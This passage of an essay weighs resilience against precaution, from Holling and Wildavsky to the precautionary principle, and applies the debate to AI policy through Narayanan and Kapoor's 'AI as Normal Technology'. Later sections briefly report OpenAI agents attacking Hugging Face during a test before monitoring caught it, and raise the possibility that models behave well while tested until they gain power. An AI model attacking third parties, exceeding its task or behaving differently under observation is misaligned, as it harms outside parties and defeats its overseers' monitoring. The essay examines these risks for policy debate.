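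He concluded that reducing the variation in a living system inevitably makes the regulated part less resilient. His evidence included cases like the budworm and a comparison of the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive. The range was about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals, 30°C for cold-blooded water animals and 20°C for birds and mammals, which keep their temperature nearly constant. Three groups of animals are limited evidence for a law about forests and economies. Birds and mammals have also done very well, although they use about ten times as much energy as cold-blooded animals. Tight control can apparently last for a long time if the system keeps supplying the energy or other resources it requires.

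### What resilience costs

Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* describes how Holling's idea later spread to fields such as public health and the protection of critical infrastructure. People in these fields have several ways to make a system more resilient, all of which make it less efficient in ordinary times.

Redundancy means having spare parts that can do the same job. If a pump has a 1% chance of failing in an emergency, two independent pumps have only a 0.01% chance of both failing. But if one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the chance that both fail is about 0.11%, or 11 times as high. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami left only one of 13 emergency diesel generators working.

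Using different kinds of equipment reduces the risk that one fault will disable everything at once. A plant could keep different kinds of generators in different places, though it would then need more kinds of spare parts and training. Organisations usually save money by all buying the same product, but a fault in that product can then affect them all. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, while computers that did not run its software kept working.

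Slack is capacity that people don't normally use. In a standard queue model, where incidents arrive at random and a security team handles them one at a time, a team that is busy 80% of the time keeps each incident waiting, on average, four times as long as it takes to handle one. For a team that is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 19 times the handling time. If incidents rise by 10%, the first team's average wait grows to about seven times the handling time, while the second team's backlog keeps growing. In a quiet year, though, the first team's extra staff look like waste.

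Separating the parts of a system can stop damage from spreading. Holling describes an experiment with a predatory mite and the plant-eating mite it hunted. When the mites could move freely around an enclosure, their numbers swung more and more wildly. When barriers slowed them down, both species persisted, because mites could recolonise areas where they had died out. The barriers might not have helped if they had stopped all movement. Similarly, a hospital that divides its network can contain a cyberattack, but its departments still need some way to share records.

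People also need to be able to improvise when no plan fits. On 11 September 2001, boat crews evacuated several hundred thousand people from Lower Manhattan, although nobody had planned such an evacuation. They had boats, local knowledge and enough freedom to act. An organisation that gives its staff this freedom has to train them and accept some mistakes that a strict rule would have prevented.

### Wildavsky's argument

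The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that modern societies spent too much on prevention, which he called anticipation. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that it usually does better to learn from errors and recover from them.

One argument against precaution is that most of the dangers people fear never occur. This is probably true if we count every fear equally, but nobody has a complete record of past warnings, and some dangers failed to occur because people prevented them. Counting dangers also ignores how severe they are, and one disaster can do more harm than a thousand precautions against dangers that were never real.

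Wildavsky also claimed that the dangers that occur are often ones nobody foresaw. His claim is more convincing about the details of a danger than about its general type. British planners expected a pandemic, but not one that spread like Covid-19. People had identified the dangers of asbestos and the space shuttle's O-rings years earlier, but others did not act. A government can therefore prepare for broad types of disaster even if it can't predict the next one, and it should not assume that every surprise was unforeseeable.

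His third claim is that prevention uses up resources a society needs for its general ability to cope. Suppose a country lists 50 possible disasters, each with a 2% chance of happening in the next decade and causing £10 billion of damage. Preventing each one would cost £150 million. Unlisted disasters will cause another £10 billion of damage on average. For £4 billion, the country could instead build general capacity, such as spare hospital beds and trained emergency workers, which would halve the damage from any disaster.

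| Policy | Cost | Average damage avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent all 50 listed disasters | £7.5 billion | £10 billion | £2.5 billion |
| Build general capacity | £4 billion | £10 billion | £6 billion |
| Do both | £11.5 billion | £15 billion | £3.5 billion |

Wildavsky's policy does better here, but it would do worse if the list included every disaster, because general capacity would then prevent only £5 billion of damage, for a net gain of £1 billion. The result also depends on the government putting its savings into general capacity, when it might cut taxes instead.

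He made a broader version of this claim about wealth. Richer societies can afford better food, housing and medicine, so an expensive rule can cause deaths by making people poorer. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, concludes from this that rules must save more people than they kill. In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated that roughly every $15 million of lost income leads to one extra death. If so, a rule that costs $30 million for each life it saves kills two people for every one it saves.

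But this figure is hard to estimate, partly because illness is a cause of poverty as well as a result of it. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, accepted that wealth had made societies safer on average but doubted that a little more wealth always makes them safer. He pointed out that Utah was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy.

Finally, Wildavsky argues that people learn to be safe through trial and error. If they forbid every trial that might go wrong, they never find out which precautions work. They may also replace a familiar danger with one they know less about. For example, many manufacturers removed the chemical bisphenol A from plastics, and some replaced it with bisphenol S, which later studies suggested had similar effects on hormones.

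The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 was an early challenge to this view. Four days later, Wildavsky wrote in a letter (*Trial Without Error*, 1979) that it did not refute his thesis, because accidents show that risk is part of life. The industry learned from the accident and set up an institute to share safety lessons. But it could have learned earlier from a 1977 incident at a plant in Ohio, where the same type of valve had stuck open and operators had also misread what was happening. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Trial and error makes people safer only if those who learn from an error tell others who could repeat it.

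### Losses that nobody can learn from

A society can't learn from an error that destroys it. Wildavsky had accepted this a decade before his book, when he and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from when the slightest error could lead to catastrophe. If one of the 50 disasters in the example would leave nobody to respond, general capacity would not help against it, so it would still make sense to pay £150 million to prevent that one.

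Repeated small gambles can also end in ruin. If a society takes 100 independent gambles, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, it has about a 63% chance of being destroyed. People could easily become more confident after surviving the first 20, even though the next one would be just as dangerous.

A society can also recover on average while some of its members do not. If a technology raises the incomes of 99% of people by 3% and leaves the other 1% with nothing, average income rises by about 2%. Katzman observed that people are least willing to accept technologies that benefit many and concentrate the harm on a few. He was surprised that Wildavsky criticised the American system of suing for damages, since compensation is one way to help those who are harmed recover. Money cannot compensate someone who has died, though, so recovery on average may still be unacceptable.

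### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The best-known weak version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures just because they lack full scientific certainty. This is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and few people would insist on full certainty anyway.

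Strong versions of the precautionary principle place the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. Campaigners and scientists took this position at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin. The strictest form forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that bans a new drug until a company proves it safe protects people from side effects, but patients may die waiting for it. After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed nuclear plants faster than it had planned and burned more coal. A 2019 study by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear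 advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Supporters can reply by limiting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Sunstein supported such a principle for catastrophes. Gardiner (2006) proposed choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the outcome they can guarantee, and face an unacceptable outcome under the other options. The outcomes they consider must also be realistic. These limits keep the principle from forbidding everything, and the last one stops people from basing policy on absurd disasters. But people still have to agree on what is realistic, and they may see a realistic catastrophe both in allowing a technology and in restricting it. For example, a ban on advanced AI might prevent a loss of control but delay the treatment that would have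 stopped a pandemic.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply much of Wildavsky's approach to AI. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. They therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their view of AI is wrong.

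Some of their proposals would be useful under almost any view of AI. These include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring more technical experts in government, requiring companies to report accidents, and building early warning systems. They think other proposals, such as encouraging companies to publish open models, would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course may be impossible once a model is open.

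"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, its term for limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open models. It expects such limits to fail because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread. Limits would also leave more people dependent on a few models, and attackers could then exploit one flaw in many places. A society that had relied on such limits would be badly prepared when someone leaked or stole a powerful model.

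Their follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), concedes that attackers don't have to wait while businesses slowly adopt AI. It recommends using AI to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and paying experts who report them. It also recommends better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking who has access to dangerous materials, to protect against biological attacks. These measures would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

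Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. The table gives examples of these responses to three dangers, including measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

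| Danger | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a hospital | Prosecute people who sell attack tools | Find and repair flaws before attackers do | Restore computers from copies kept offline |
| Biological attack | Screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials | Detect outbreaks early and improve ventilation | Treat patients and develop vaccines |
| AI failure at a waterworks | Keep AI away from controls that could poison the supply | Limit what it can change without approval | Run the pumps by hand |

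Cybersecurity provides the best historical support for this approach. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these tools ended up helping defenders, who also have better access to their own systems. They acknowledge that the change was painful and that teenagers brought down major websites in the early years of the internet. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a flaw-finding tool doesn't decide to attack a third party, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face.

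Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience requires laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies almost single-handedly. This weakens their case in practice, because a hospital that never receives the money to repair its computers remains unprotected, even if repairing them would have been the better policy.

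### Why AI may need more precaution

AI systems can act faster than people can respond. For example, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm about the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack was over. Hugging Face recovered, which is some evidence of resilience, but a company that notices an attack so late cannot count on stopping a more harmful one.

Copies of an AI model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use different AI systems, and each system has an independent 1% chance of failing during the year. About ten will fail, and neighbouring hospitals can take the affected patients. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same model, and it has a 1% chance of a fault that disables every copy, the average number of failures is still ten. But there is now a 1% chance that all 1,000 systems fail, perhaps on the same day, leaving no neighbouring hospitals able to help. Using several models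 would reduce this danger, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on a few developers.

Some AI harms may be irreversible, such as deaths in a biological attack or a permanent loss of human control, which would leave people unable to organise a recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by pursuing goals its developers never intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. But the risk may also be well above zero, and people have to choose policies before research settles it.

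### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments that act too early on AI risks may lock in weak or badly designed measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" (cited in Xavier, 2026, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*). The dilemma is less acute for some risks. Criminals already use AI to commit fraud, for example, so governments can act on that now, even though nobody has good figures on how common it is.

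For less certain risks, Xavier recommends triggers that automatically tighten controls, and reviews every three or six months, though he has not tested this framework. Kolt and colleagues prefer broad standards to detailed rules because nobody can list every future danger. Regulators could combine the two by setting triggers that require a minimum response and keeping the power to do more. If they relied on discretion alone, they could move the limit after every warning, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings.

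Kolt and colleagues also explain when it makes sense to act on weak evidence. If harm spreads through connected systems, delay can multiply the damage, while the cost of acting early usually grows steadily. Suppose regulators suspect a fault in software that controls power grids. A real fault would cause £1 million of damage if they acted now, and the damage would double with every month they waited. Safeguards would cost £2 million a month.

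Waiting six months would save £12 million on safeguards but add £63 million of damage if the fault is real. Acting now is therefore cheaper if the chance of a real fault is above about 19%. Waiting a year would save £24 million but add over £4 billion of damage if the fault is real, so acting now would be cheaper if that chance is above about 0.6%. If the damage grew by only £1 million a month, waiting a year would be cheaper even if the fault were certain to be real.

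This is a good argument for acting early against harms that spread, but it depends on how long they keep spreading. If the damage stopped growing at £64 million because the fault had reached every vulnerable grid, acting now would be better than waiting a year only at probabilities above about 38%. For AI, nobody has reliable estimates of how fast a failure would spread or where it would stop. Kolt and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work out the thresholds for particular cases. They suggest, for example, that regulators could tighten safety standards when early test results show a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final report.

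### The facts in dispute

The most important factual disagreement is whether people will be able to recover from the first serious failure of a very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to discover bad behaviour while a system is still doing unimportant work, and to redesign it before anyone trusts it with more. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 partly fit this expectation. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before anyone had trusted the research model with a real job. Models that recognise tests may also behave well until they have more power.

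*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that slow early effects would not show that AI resembles past technologies. It says their policy conclusions may still be right, because countries must not slow their own defences while adversaries improve their attacks. People who disagree about what AI is can therefore support the same measures, such as repairing hospitals' computers.

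People also disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer probably varies by field. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a hospital may run equipment that nobody can update, and there is no similarly quick way to protect people from a new virus. A policy that works well for web browsers may therefore be much too weak for biological risks.

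Another disagreement is about how long restrictions can keep dangerous abilities scarce. Narayanan and Kapoor think that public models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. If so, restrictions mainly give defenders a short time to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept restrictions for that purpose more readily than other kinds. Restrictions would be far more valuable if governments could keep dangerous abilities scarce for ten years. Whether they could depends on how quickly the cost of training falls and whether rival countries would cooperate.

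Each side also worries that the other's mistake would be hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that emergency controls on AI would permanently expand the government's power over what people can publish and build. Their own account of encryption is somewhat reassuring, because the American government restricted the software but lifted most of the limits after court rulings and political pressure. That took years, and restrictions with an expiry date might have ended sooner. By contrast, governments cannot recall a dangerous model once people around the world have downloaded it.
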